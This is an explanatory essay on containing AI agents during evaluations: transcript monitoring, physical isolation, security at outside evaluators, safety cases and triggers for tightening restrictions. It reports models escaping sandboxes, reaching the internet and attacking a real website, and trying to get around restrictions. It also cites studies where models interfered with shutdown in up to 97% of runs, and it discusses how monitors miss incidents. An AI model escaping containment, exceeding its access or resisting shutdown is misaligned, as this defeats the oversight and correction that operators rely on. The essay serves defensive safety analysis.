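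Stating the scope once at the start of a long run is not enough. In Anthropic's re-runs with Mythos 5, a reminder of the scope lost much of its effect within a few turns. Testers could repeat the scope automatically, especially when an agent replaces its full record with a summary.

### Finding incidents afterwards

Testers also need to search the records of finished runs, because a barrier or live monitor may have missed something. Before the summer, Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Sampling is a poor way to find rare incidents. If seven of a company's transcripts contained a serious incident, and it reviewed a random 1% of all its transcripts, it would have about a 7% chance of seeing at least one of the seven.

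The incident with Opus 4.6 went unnoticed from January to August 2026. Anthropic's July scan of about 141,000 transcripts missed it because an AI agent's search had overlooked a set of runs with internet access. The company had relied on that search because it was in a hurry to disclose any incidents. Staff noticed the missing runs only while gathering records for METR.

The error was in choosing which transcripts to scan, so reading the chosen ones more carefully would not have helped. In its wider search, Anthropic checked each of about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, so it no longer had to know in advance which tests had been online.

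The wider search found all four known incidents again and no others as severe. This is a useful check on the method, but four is a small number. If the search detects each incident independently with probability *r*, it finds all four with probability *r*^4, which is 5% when *r* is about 0.47. This result is therefore consistent with a search that misses about half of all incidents. Anthropic also knew about the four when it began the wider search, so they are an easier test than incidents nobody has seen.

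Testers can improve this estimate by hiding realistic records of invented incidents among the real records and counting how many the search finds. Some of the invented records should show the model arguing that everything is simulated. Anthropic found that its new monitors, which check finished transcripts, including the model's reasoning, would have caught two of the three main incidents but missed the one involving Mythos 5.

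After its own incident, AISI combined automated scanning with expert reading. It has also released Transect, which it describes as a tool for following an agent's work and checking an interpretation of that work against the transcript. Even late discovery can limit further harm. AISI worked with GitHub, the platform its agents had used, to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the people they had contacted.

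An outside investigator is useful partly because the people who designed a search may not notice what it misses. Anthropic has given METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and permitted its employees to share confidential information with it. The initial agreement lasts eight weeks, and both sides can agree to extend it.

### How far to isolate a test

Evaluators differ on how much access to the outside world a test needs. Anthropic's default is no internet access. AISI also requires a justification for access, but it is building controls to restrict what agents can do while keeping its simulated networks realistic. A stricter choice would be full physical isolation, with no cable or wireless link between the test machines and any outside network.

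Physical isolation would protect against both main ways agents reached the internet in 2026. With no network connection, a wrong setting could not put the agent online, and an unknown software flaw would be of little use to it. The test's safety would also depend much less on live monitoring, but people would still have to take care when moving files in and out.

The main objection to removing internet access is that the test would become less realistic. A human attacker can look things up and download tools, so an agent that can't may score below its real ability. Engineers might then build a barrier too weak for an agent with internet access. AISI had allowed internet access for this reason.

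Testers can restore much of the realism lost through isolation by copying the necessary tools and documents into the isolated network. They cannot easily copy live services or the people who use them, and an agent may notice their absence. But no acceptable test would let an agent attack real people, so being unable to observe such attacks is not a good reason to allow an outside connection. Testers could also measure how isolation affects scores by running a small, closely supervised set of tasks with and without a restricted connection. If the scores were similar, they could leave the connection off for the remaining tasks.

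Developers normally keep the weights of their best models on their own computers, so an outside evaluator's sandbox has to connect to the developer. Anthropic's rules permit this one connection and require partners to keep the access keys outside the sandbox. To isolate the test physically, the developer would have to either put the weights on isolated machines at the evaluator's site, where someone might steal them, or bring the evaluator to its own site, where the evaluator would depend on the developer's staff and equipment. Physical isolation is therefore easier for a developer's own tests and for models whose weights anyone can download.

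Physical isolation makes the most sense when a test is very dangerous and testers can supply everything it needs locally. If a test needs the internet, Anthropic works with the evaluator to determine whether they can reliably detect when the model goes outside the test's scope and stop the run. This is sensible, but it makes safety depend on the monitor, and long hacking runs are difficult to monitor.

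### Security at outside evaluators

Independent tests spread unreleased models, and the responsibility for containing them, across many organisations. Before the summer's incidents, the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence and security think tank, examined the risks through three workshops and consultations, involving 39 experts in all. Its report, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), found the security risks of outside access "poorly mapped and inadequately standardised". Developers restrict access because they worry about security, so evaluators lack the information they need for a good test.

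Compare the Cloud's *RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations riddled with security gaps* reports that access varies greatly between companies and countries, with no common framework for granting or withdrawing it and no standard way to manage credentials. Hurel and colleagues propose a matrix that rates six kinds of access, from sending a model questions to inspecting its internals, against seven kinds of risk, including model theft, stolen credentials, and access that continues after it should have ended. Google, which has an interest in how much access outsiders get, supported the project.

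Most of these risks concern what people might do to a model or with it, but the incidents showed that a model might itself do harm from an evaluator's computers. All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in exercises built by the same outside firm, which shows how one supplier's mistake can affect several models. The software company Hexnode describes a similar case, in which a configuration error at the security firm Irregular gave an OpenAI model internet access during a capture-the-flag exercise. The model attacked a real website that had the same name as the fictional target. Irregular paused its evaluations and notified those affected.

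A target's name also misled Opus 4.7, so evaluators should check whether an invented name belongs to anyone. This takes minutes and requires no advanced security. Small evaluators may find more expensive precautions harder to afford. Anthropic wants partners to have the model look for flaws in the sandbox's configuration, then try to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People must supervise this escape test closely, and it must run without an internet connection, ideally inside another sandbox. Anthropic recommends a long escape test because the evaluation itself may involve thousands of runs.

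Anthropic has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to these practices, and says it follows them itself. A commitment is weaker evidence than an inspection, and outside tests seem easy to overlook. In April, Anthropic began a company-wide security effort that came to involve about 150 product engineers but missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". The practices also don't yet cover everyone with a model that lacks these safeguards. At the end of August, Anthropic was still writing similar ones for partners who use Mythos 5 for purposes other than evaluation.

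Governments have so far offered guidance. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Securing AI testing environments* advises testers to consider in advance how an agent could misuse its tools, to issue credentials that expire quickly, and to rehearse an emergency shutdown. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) sets out a plan to develop shared practices with industry. These could later inform formal standards, but AISI does not seek to impose requirements on developers. In the meantime, an evaluator that works for several developers may have to follow different security rules for each.

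## When should containment be tightened if nothing has gone wrong?

Most of these precautions followed an incident. Operators of a compliant system have had no such warning, and the first may be a serious breach. To tighten containment in time, they need to know what their confidence in it depends on and notice when that changes.

Engineers in several industries use safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a given setting. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) adapts the method to AI. In its version, the developer argues that the chance of a catastrophe will stay below an agreed limit, such as 0.1%, for a fixed period in a specified setting. Regulators have to reassess the case before they extend the period, much as they renew certificates for nuclear plants.

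### Three ways to argue that a system is safe

Clymer and colleagues sort the arguments in a safety case into categories. Three of them apply directly to an agent in a sandbox.

| Argument | Claim about the agent | Main evidence | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inability | It could not do serious harm, even outside the sandbox | It fails hard tasks despite good tools and extra training | A new model, better scaffolding or a larger budget |
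| Control | It could do harm, but the barriers would stop it | The best available attackers fail to get out | A stronger attacker or a changed configuration |
| Trustworthiness | It could get out and do harm, but would not try | It behaves well in many different tests | A situation unlike those in the tests |

A fourth category, deference, relies on credible AI advisers to judge whether other systems are safe. Companies have taken a small step in this direction. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes Claude's review of the risk assessment.

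Inability is the simplest safety argument when it is true, because it assumes nothing about the barriers or the agent's motives. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, several of them from AISI, showed how to make this argument for hacking in *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024). The developer lists the ways the model could contribute to serious harm, including who might attack and what they might target. For each one, evaluators choose proxy tasks, which are simpler tasks that any model capable of the harm could also do. They then try to get the model's best performance on them. If it still fails, the developer argues that it could not do the harm either.

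An inability argument can stop holding even if no agent misbehaves. Suppose that in late 2025 an operator had argued that its agents could not break out, using the hardest level of SandboxEscapeBench as a proxy. The argument would have looked sound until Mythos Preview solved most of that level a few months later. It would then have failed even if the operator's barriers and the agents' conduct had not changed.

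The other two arguments then have to support the whole case. Suppose a developer wants the chance of a serious breach to be at most 0.1% over a year in which an agent does 10,000 runs. The developer puts the chance that the agent has the necessary skill at 1%, the chance that it tries to get out at some point in the year at 20%, and the chance that the barriers fail if a skilled agent tries at 50%:

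0.01 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.001, or 0.1%

A new model that certainly has the skill then replaces the old one. If nothing else changes, the chance of a breach rises to 10%, a hundred times the limit. To get back to 0.1%, the developer has to reduce the product of the other two factors a hundredfold.

Doing this through trustworthiness alone would be very hard. The developer would have to show that the chance of the agent trying during the year had fallen from 20% to 0.2%. Spread over 10,000 runs, that is about one attempt per five million runs. By the 3/*n* rule, supporting that rate would take 15 million clean, independent and representative tests.

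A developer relying on control alone would have to show that the chance of the barriers failing had fallen from 50% to 0.5%. About 600 failed attacks would be enough if the agent had only one attempt before someone stopped it, but it would take 60,000 if the agent could make a hundred attempts unnoticed. That is still 250 times fewer than 15 million, and testers can launch attacks at will, which is easier than recreating the full range of situations an agent will meet. However, the attacks would have to be as skilled and varied as the agent's own, and no number of them can rule out an unknown flaw.

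Clymer and colleagues expected developers to rely first on arguments about inability, then control, and then trustworthiness as systems became more powerful. They thought the trustworthiness arguments would probably require fundamental research advances. Tests can miss rare inputs that make a system misbehave, and a system might be deliberately waiting for a good opportunity to misbehave.

Anthropic's August report already combines all three kinds of argument. Anthropic thinks its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and "very unlikely" to have a severe, hidden misalignment that affects their behaviour everywhere. If a model did have such a misalignment, Anthropic thinks its safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. For this worst case, it therefore relies more on its judgement of the models' character than on its safeguards.

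### Should good behaviour count?

AISI and Anthropic put different weight on trustworthiness. In its follow-up on the July incident, AISI wrote that test environments must prevent harm by models "regardless of whether they behave as expected". Anthropic regards secure infrastructure as one of several necessary layers and thinks Claude should behave well "when other layers fail".

AISI's case is strong for tests. Evaluators run tests partly because they do not yet know how a model will behave, so a test environment should not depend on the model behaving well to be safe. Anthropic's own audit of Mythos 5 missed the model's most serious misalignment. Barriers also protect against harm unrelated to the model's motives, such as harm from honest mistakes or misuse by people. Ignoring good behaviour when setting containment has fairly few drawbacks in a test, because the agent doesn't have to deal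 with real customers or change real systems.

Anthropic's case is stronger for agents in ordinary use. An agent that writes to customers can send a harmful message without crossing any boundary. No barrier can block every harmful message and still let all the useful ones through, so the operator has to rely on the agent's judgement in using the access its work requires. Barriers also have unknown flaws, as OpenAI found when its strongest models escaped from hardened virtual machines. A careful model may still stop when a barrier fails.

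The two positions are compatible as long as each organisation only wants its own layer to be strong. They conflict when someone uses good behaviour as a reason to accept a weaker barrier. Suppose two operators each want at most one breach in 10,000 runs. One ignores the agent's behaviour and builds a barrier that lets through one attempt in 10,000. The other estimates that the agent tries to cross the boundary in one run in 100, and builds a cheaper barrier that lets through one attempt in 100.

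If the estimate is wrong and the agent pushes against the barrier in every run, the weaker barrier allows one breach in 100 runs and the stronger one allows one in 10,000. But if an undiscovered flaw makes both barriers useless, both operators depend entirely on the agent's behaviour. An agent that pushes only once in 100 runs would cause one breach in 100 runs, and a reckless one might cause a breach in every run.

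In a test environment, operators should therefore design barriers that do not rely on the agent's good behaviour, and treat good behaviour as an extra margin of safety. They should still train and test for it, since that margin may be needed. In ordinary use, operators have to rely on good behaviour to some extent, but they can limit this to the actions that the agent's work requires. For example, an agent that must send emails has to be trusted with email, but that does not justify giving it access to the payroll.

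### Triggers that do not need an incident

UK AISI admitted that it had been too slow to reconsider its internet connection as models improved. Its staff knew how to restrict the connection, because they already used fine-grained network controls in all their other evaluations. They lacked a trigger, a condition agreed in advance that would have made them review the connection.

One trigger is a capability threshold, a level of ability that the developer sets in advance. When a model reaches it, the developer must strengthen protections, however well the model behaves. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (revised April 2025) sets two levels, High and Critical, for hacking, biological and chemical weapons, and AI self-improvement. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level needs them during development too. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety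 Framework (September 2025 version) sets similar critical capability levels, with earlier alerts when a model is approaching one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also requires regular risk reports and provides for their external review.

These company-wide thresholds are too broad to settle most questions about a particular sandbox, but operators can add narrower ones. For example, AISI could have ruled that no model able to finish a certain attack simulation would get an open internet connection. That rule would have applied to Mythos 5 before its first run, without anyone having to foresee the fake identities or the malicious code. But a threshold works only if evaluators measure ability accurately. If a test's token limit is too low, a model may cross the threshold months before anyone notices.

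In a scheduled review, staff look at each barrier again on a fixed date, regardless of test scores, and ask whether they would still approve it. The interval is hard to choose. Suppose AISI had reviewed its internet access every March and September. The March 2026 review would have come before the announcement of Mythos Preview in April, and the next one about two months after the incident. Operators can avoid this gap by also reviewing barriers whenever they start using a more capable model. Google DeepMind's first framework, from 2024, combined the two approaches, aiming for evaluations after every sixfold increase in effective computing power and every three months of progress in fine-tuning.

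Forecasts allow operators to act even earlier, which matters when a stronger barrier takes time to build. Suppose tests show that a barrier holds against agents with a time horizon of up to *C* hours on hacking tasks. If the horizon doubles every *d* months and a replacement barrier takes *L* months to build, work on it should start when the horizon reaches

*C* × 2^(−*L*/*d*)

If the limit is eight hours, the horizon doubles every four months and building takes three months, the operator should start building when the horizon reaches about 4.8 hours. If the horizon begins doubling every two months, this falls to about 2.8 hours. A threshold that was once low enough can therefore become too high just because progress has accelerated.

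Forecasts are the least reliable of these triggers, since trends can change and a barrier's limit is uncertain. However, tightening too early is a less serious error than tightening too late. If progress is slower than expected, the operator has a better barrier a few months before it is needed, whereas if progress is faster and the operator has waited for a test result, a model may be running inside a barrier that cannot hold it.

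### Anthropic's decisions of November 2026

In November 2026, Anthropic acted twice on what it expected rather than on something that had gone wrong. One of its thresholds is met when AI-assisted research doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. On 9 November, the company published a system card for Mythos 5.2 in which it judged, with some uncertainty, that this model had not met the threshold. The next day, it stated in a securities filing that the company had met it. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing, which bases the decision on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress".

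The two statements are consistent, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. The threshold concerns the pace of research, not escape from a sandbox, but a faster pace makes every containment test go out of date sooner. If capabilities improve twice as fast, a review every six months has to cover as much change as an annual review did before.

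Outside evidence suggests that the decision was reasonable and perhaps late. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An early warning threshold is of little use if the company recognises months later that a model has crossed it.

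Anthropic's other decision was to delay pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued in September for slowing AI capabilities progress so that work on preventing risks could keep up. On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, announced a delay of at least six weeks, from November to January. The delay was mainly meant to improve the security of the model's weights and its alignment, and no incident or suspected incident had prompted it. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from capabilities work to alignment and related projects.

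Amodei calls six weeks very substantial in a race in which the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks the pause will delay dangerous capabilities by much less. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the group's median estimate as two to three days, though the forecasters think their model slightly understates the delay. Research continues during the six weeks, so much of the progress is not lost. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether Anthropic might have planned to use the time and computing power for other stages of training anyway.

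The value of the six-week training pause for containment depends on how staff used it, not on how many days of capability were lost. It could be well worth the delay if they closed gaps in the systems that guard the weights, but is nearly worthless otherwise. Outsiders will be better able to judge this when Anthropic reports what changed before training resumed.

Amodei also announced an experiment that restricts models regardless of their record. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier of capabilities, Anthropic will not use it for research on making future models more capable. The philosopher and mathematician Olle Häggström thinks this is far too little. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he compares Anthropic to a driver near a cliff in thick fog who slows from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour. Lifland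 is more positive. His group estimates that keeping to the waiting period throughout a rapid acceleration in AI research would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A waiting period also gives evaluators time to study a new model before anyone depends on it.

### What should permit loosening?

Good behaviour tends to lead operators to loosen containment, as when Anthropic's staff gave Mythos Preview more access and less supervision. Trust in a model's training can also make precautions seem unnecessary before anyone has tested them, which is why AISI omitted an instruction against manipulating people.

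A long period without incidents does not show that the barrier works, since the agent may never have tried to get past it. Nor does it show how the agent would behave with access it has never had. An agent without a payment card cannot misuse one, so a year without fraud is weak evidence of what it would do with one.

Removing a barrier also raises the standard that the remaining evidence has to meet. Suppose 300 clean, representative tests support the claim that an agent pushes against the boundary in at most 1% of runs, and the barrier stops 99 pushes in 100. The expected breach rate is then at most one in 10,000 runs. To get the same assurance without the barrier, the operator would have to show that the agent pushes in at most one run in 10,000, which would take about 30,000 clean tests.

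A sound reason to loosen a restriction is that the safety case holds without it. The operator might show that another barrier covers the same harm, or that the new access could not do much damage. For instance, an agent that needs public software could download it from a local copy that nobody outside can reach. Testers would attack the new arrangement before the agent used it, and run provocation tests in which the agent had the extra access.

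Operators can also make loosening easy to reverse by adding one permission at a time and letting each expire after a limited period unless someone renews it. Anyone who wants to keep the access then has to act, whereas under AISI's old arrangement the access stayed until someone objected. A short trial does not prevent harm that is fast and permanent, however, so operators need strong evidence before they grant access that could cause such harm.

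The people who would benefit from the access should not be the only judges of the evidence. Clymer and colleagues recommend that reviewers consider a risk case alongside the safety case, with one side arguing that the system is dangerous and the other that it is safe. They also want auditors to keep checking whether a safety case still holds, and to revoke approval if it does not.

Loosening containment can sometimes reduce risk. Mythos Preview was most likely to try to get around restrictions when it lacked access that its task required. If an agent repeatedly runs into a barrier during legitimate work, the operator could provide a safe way to do that work or stop assigning it. Either would remove a reason to look for a way around the barrier, and the operator could leave the rest of the containment unchanged.

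### Accepting a restriction that nobody provoked

Under a policy of tightening containment without an incident, the agent will eventually lose a tool, a permission or a task through no fault of its own. An agent with a clean record might still accept restrictions only when it sees a good reason for them, and tests would not reveal this if every restriction in them had seemed justified. If the agent resists, tighter containment will lead to more attempts to get past it.

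Researchers have studied a more general version of this problem for over a decade. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls an AI system corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention. The paper points out that an agent pursuing almost any goal has an incentive to resist such interventions, because it cannot achieve the goal if someone shuts it down or changes what it wants.

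Suppose, for example, that an agent values finishing its task at 10 points and being shut down at zero. There is a 50% chance that its operators will press an off switch, and disabling the switch would take one point off the agent's total. The agent can expect 5 points if it leaves the switch alone and 9 if it disables it. An agent that simply maximises its points will therefore disable the switch, without any malice or particular wish to survive.

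One proposed solution is to give the agent the same 10 points if its operators shut it down. It then expects 10 points if it leaves the switch alone and 9 if it disables the switch, so it has no reason to interfere. But if the switch breaks by accident and repairing it would lose the agent one point, the agent leaves it broken, because it still expects 10 points for doing nothing and only 9 for making the repair. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues found that none of the approaches they examined, including this one, gave an agent all the properties they wanted, such as ensuring that any agents it builds will also accept shutdown.

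Current models don't calculate points in this way, and developers try to train them to accept correction. Anthropic's constitution asks Claude not to undermine legitimate human oversight. Claude may disagree openly and refuse to take part in something it considers wrong, but it should not lie, sabotage work or try to escape in order to avoid being paused or retrained. Anthropic's main reason is that training is imperfect, so a model could have harmful values without knowing it. On this view, a restriction implies only that the operators lack the evidence to rule out a problem with the model, not that it has done anything wrong.

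Models do not always accept correction. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish gave models a series of simple tasks and told them partway through that they were about to be shut down. Several models, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes interfered with the shutdown to finish the work, even when instructed not to. In some conditions they did so in up to 97% of runs. The models had done nothing to provoke the shutdown, so the results show that a model can do harmless work willingly and still resist when someone interrupts it. The results do not predict how a current agent would behave, because newer models have since replaced those tested and the rates depended heavily on the wording of the instructions.

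Evaluators could test an agent's reaction to tighter containment more directly by withdrawing a permission halfway through a simulated task. They could vary whether they explain the withdrawal and whether it follows a mistake or perfect work. Comparing the results would show whether the agent's acceptance depends on thinking it deserved the restriction. An agent that objects but complies should pass, because its objection gives operators useful information and does not weaken containment.

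In a harder test, the evaluators would tell the agent that it may no longer use a certain server but leave the old password working. A well-behaved agent would stay away from the server, and an especially helpful one would also report that the password still worked. Such reports would help operators fix mistakes they made when tightening containment.

Models may recognise such tests, so operators can also record how agents react when staff withdraw access for practical reasons during ordinary work. These occasions are less controlled than an experiment, but agents have less reason to think they are staged.

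### Cost, usefulness and who sets the thresholds

Tightening containment when nothing has gone wrong costs money and slows people down, and nobody sees the benefit if it works. The cost can still be easy to justify. Suppose a restriction costs £20,000 a year in staff time, and a breach would do £10 million of damage. The restriction pays for itself if it lowers the yearly chance of a breach by more than 0.2 percentage points. Operators will rarely know the actual reduction precisely, but they can use the calculation to separate cheap precautions they should take immediately from expensive ones that need better evidence.

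Lost usefulness is a more serious objection, because people find ways around restrictions that stop them working. A researcher whose agent can't download a tool may run the agent on a less protected computer, leaving the organisation worse off than before. Stricter containment should therefore come with an approved way for staff to do the same work.

Safety cases might also discourage the tests they depend on. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) considers a rule that would require a company to stop development if outside auditors found its safety case unconvincing. He warns that this would give companies a reason to avoid tasks on which their models might misbehave, for example by hacking tests. The rule might also stop development too late, or stop it for so long that a rival could build powerful AI first. A scheduled review gives companies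 less reason to avoid revealing tasks, because it takes place whatever the tests find.

Westover's deeper objection is that nobody yet knows how to make a convincing case that a highly capable model is safe. Judgements of safety will therefore be subjective, and companies under commercial pressure will tend to make them in their own favour. This is a good argument against treating a safety case as proof. It is a weaker argument against using a safety case to decide when to tighten containment, since an operator who cannot complete the case has a reason to strengthen the barriers.

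It is still unsettled who should decide when to tighten containment. Anthropic describes its policy as "voluntary", and it put three new versions into effect between late April and early July 2026. Its August report included an updated threshold for automated AI research. A threshold binds a company only weakly if the company can move it as its models get close. Some revisions are necessary, though, because early thresholds can turn out to be vague or impossible to measure, and Anthropic publishes comparisons showing what it has changed. Outside review helps, but METR could publish only part of its reasoning about Anthropic's pace of research because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

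Amodei now proposes to put some of these decisions into law. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began to train a new frontier model or use one internally. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test the models, and the government could block a release or an internal deployment that posed an unacceptable risk. Lifland supports these proposals but expects disputes over individual decisions because risk assessment is so immature. Westover would prefer rules that need less judgement, such as barring companies from using any model less than six months old for AI research. Such a rule is easier to enforce and harder for a company to dispute, but it would restrict a harmless model as much as a dangerous one.
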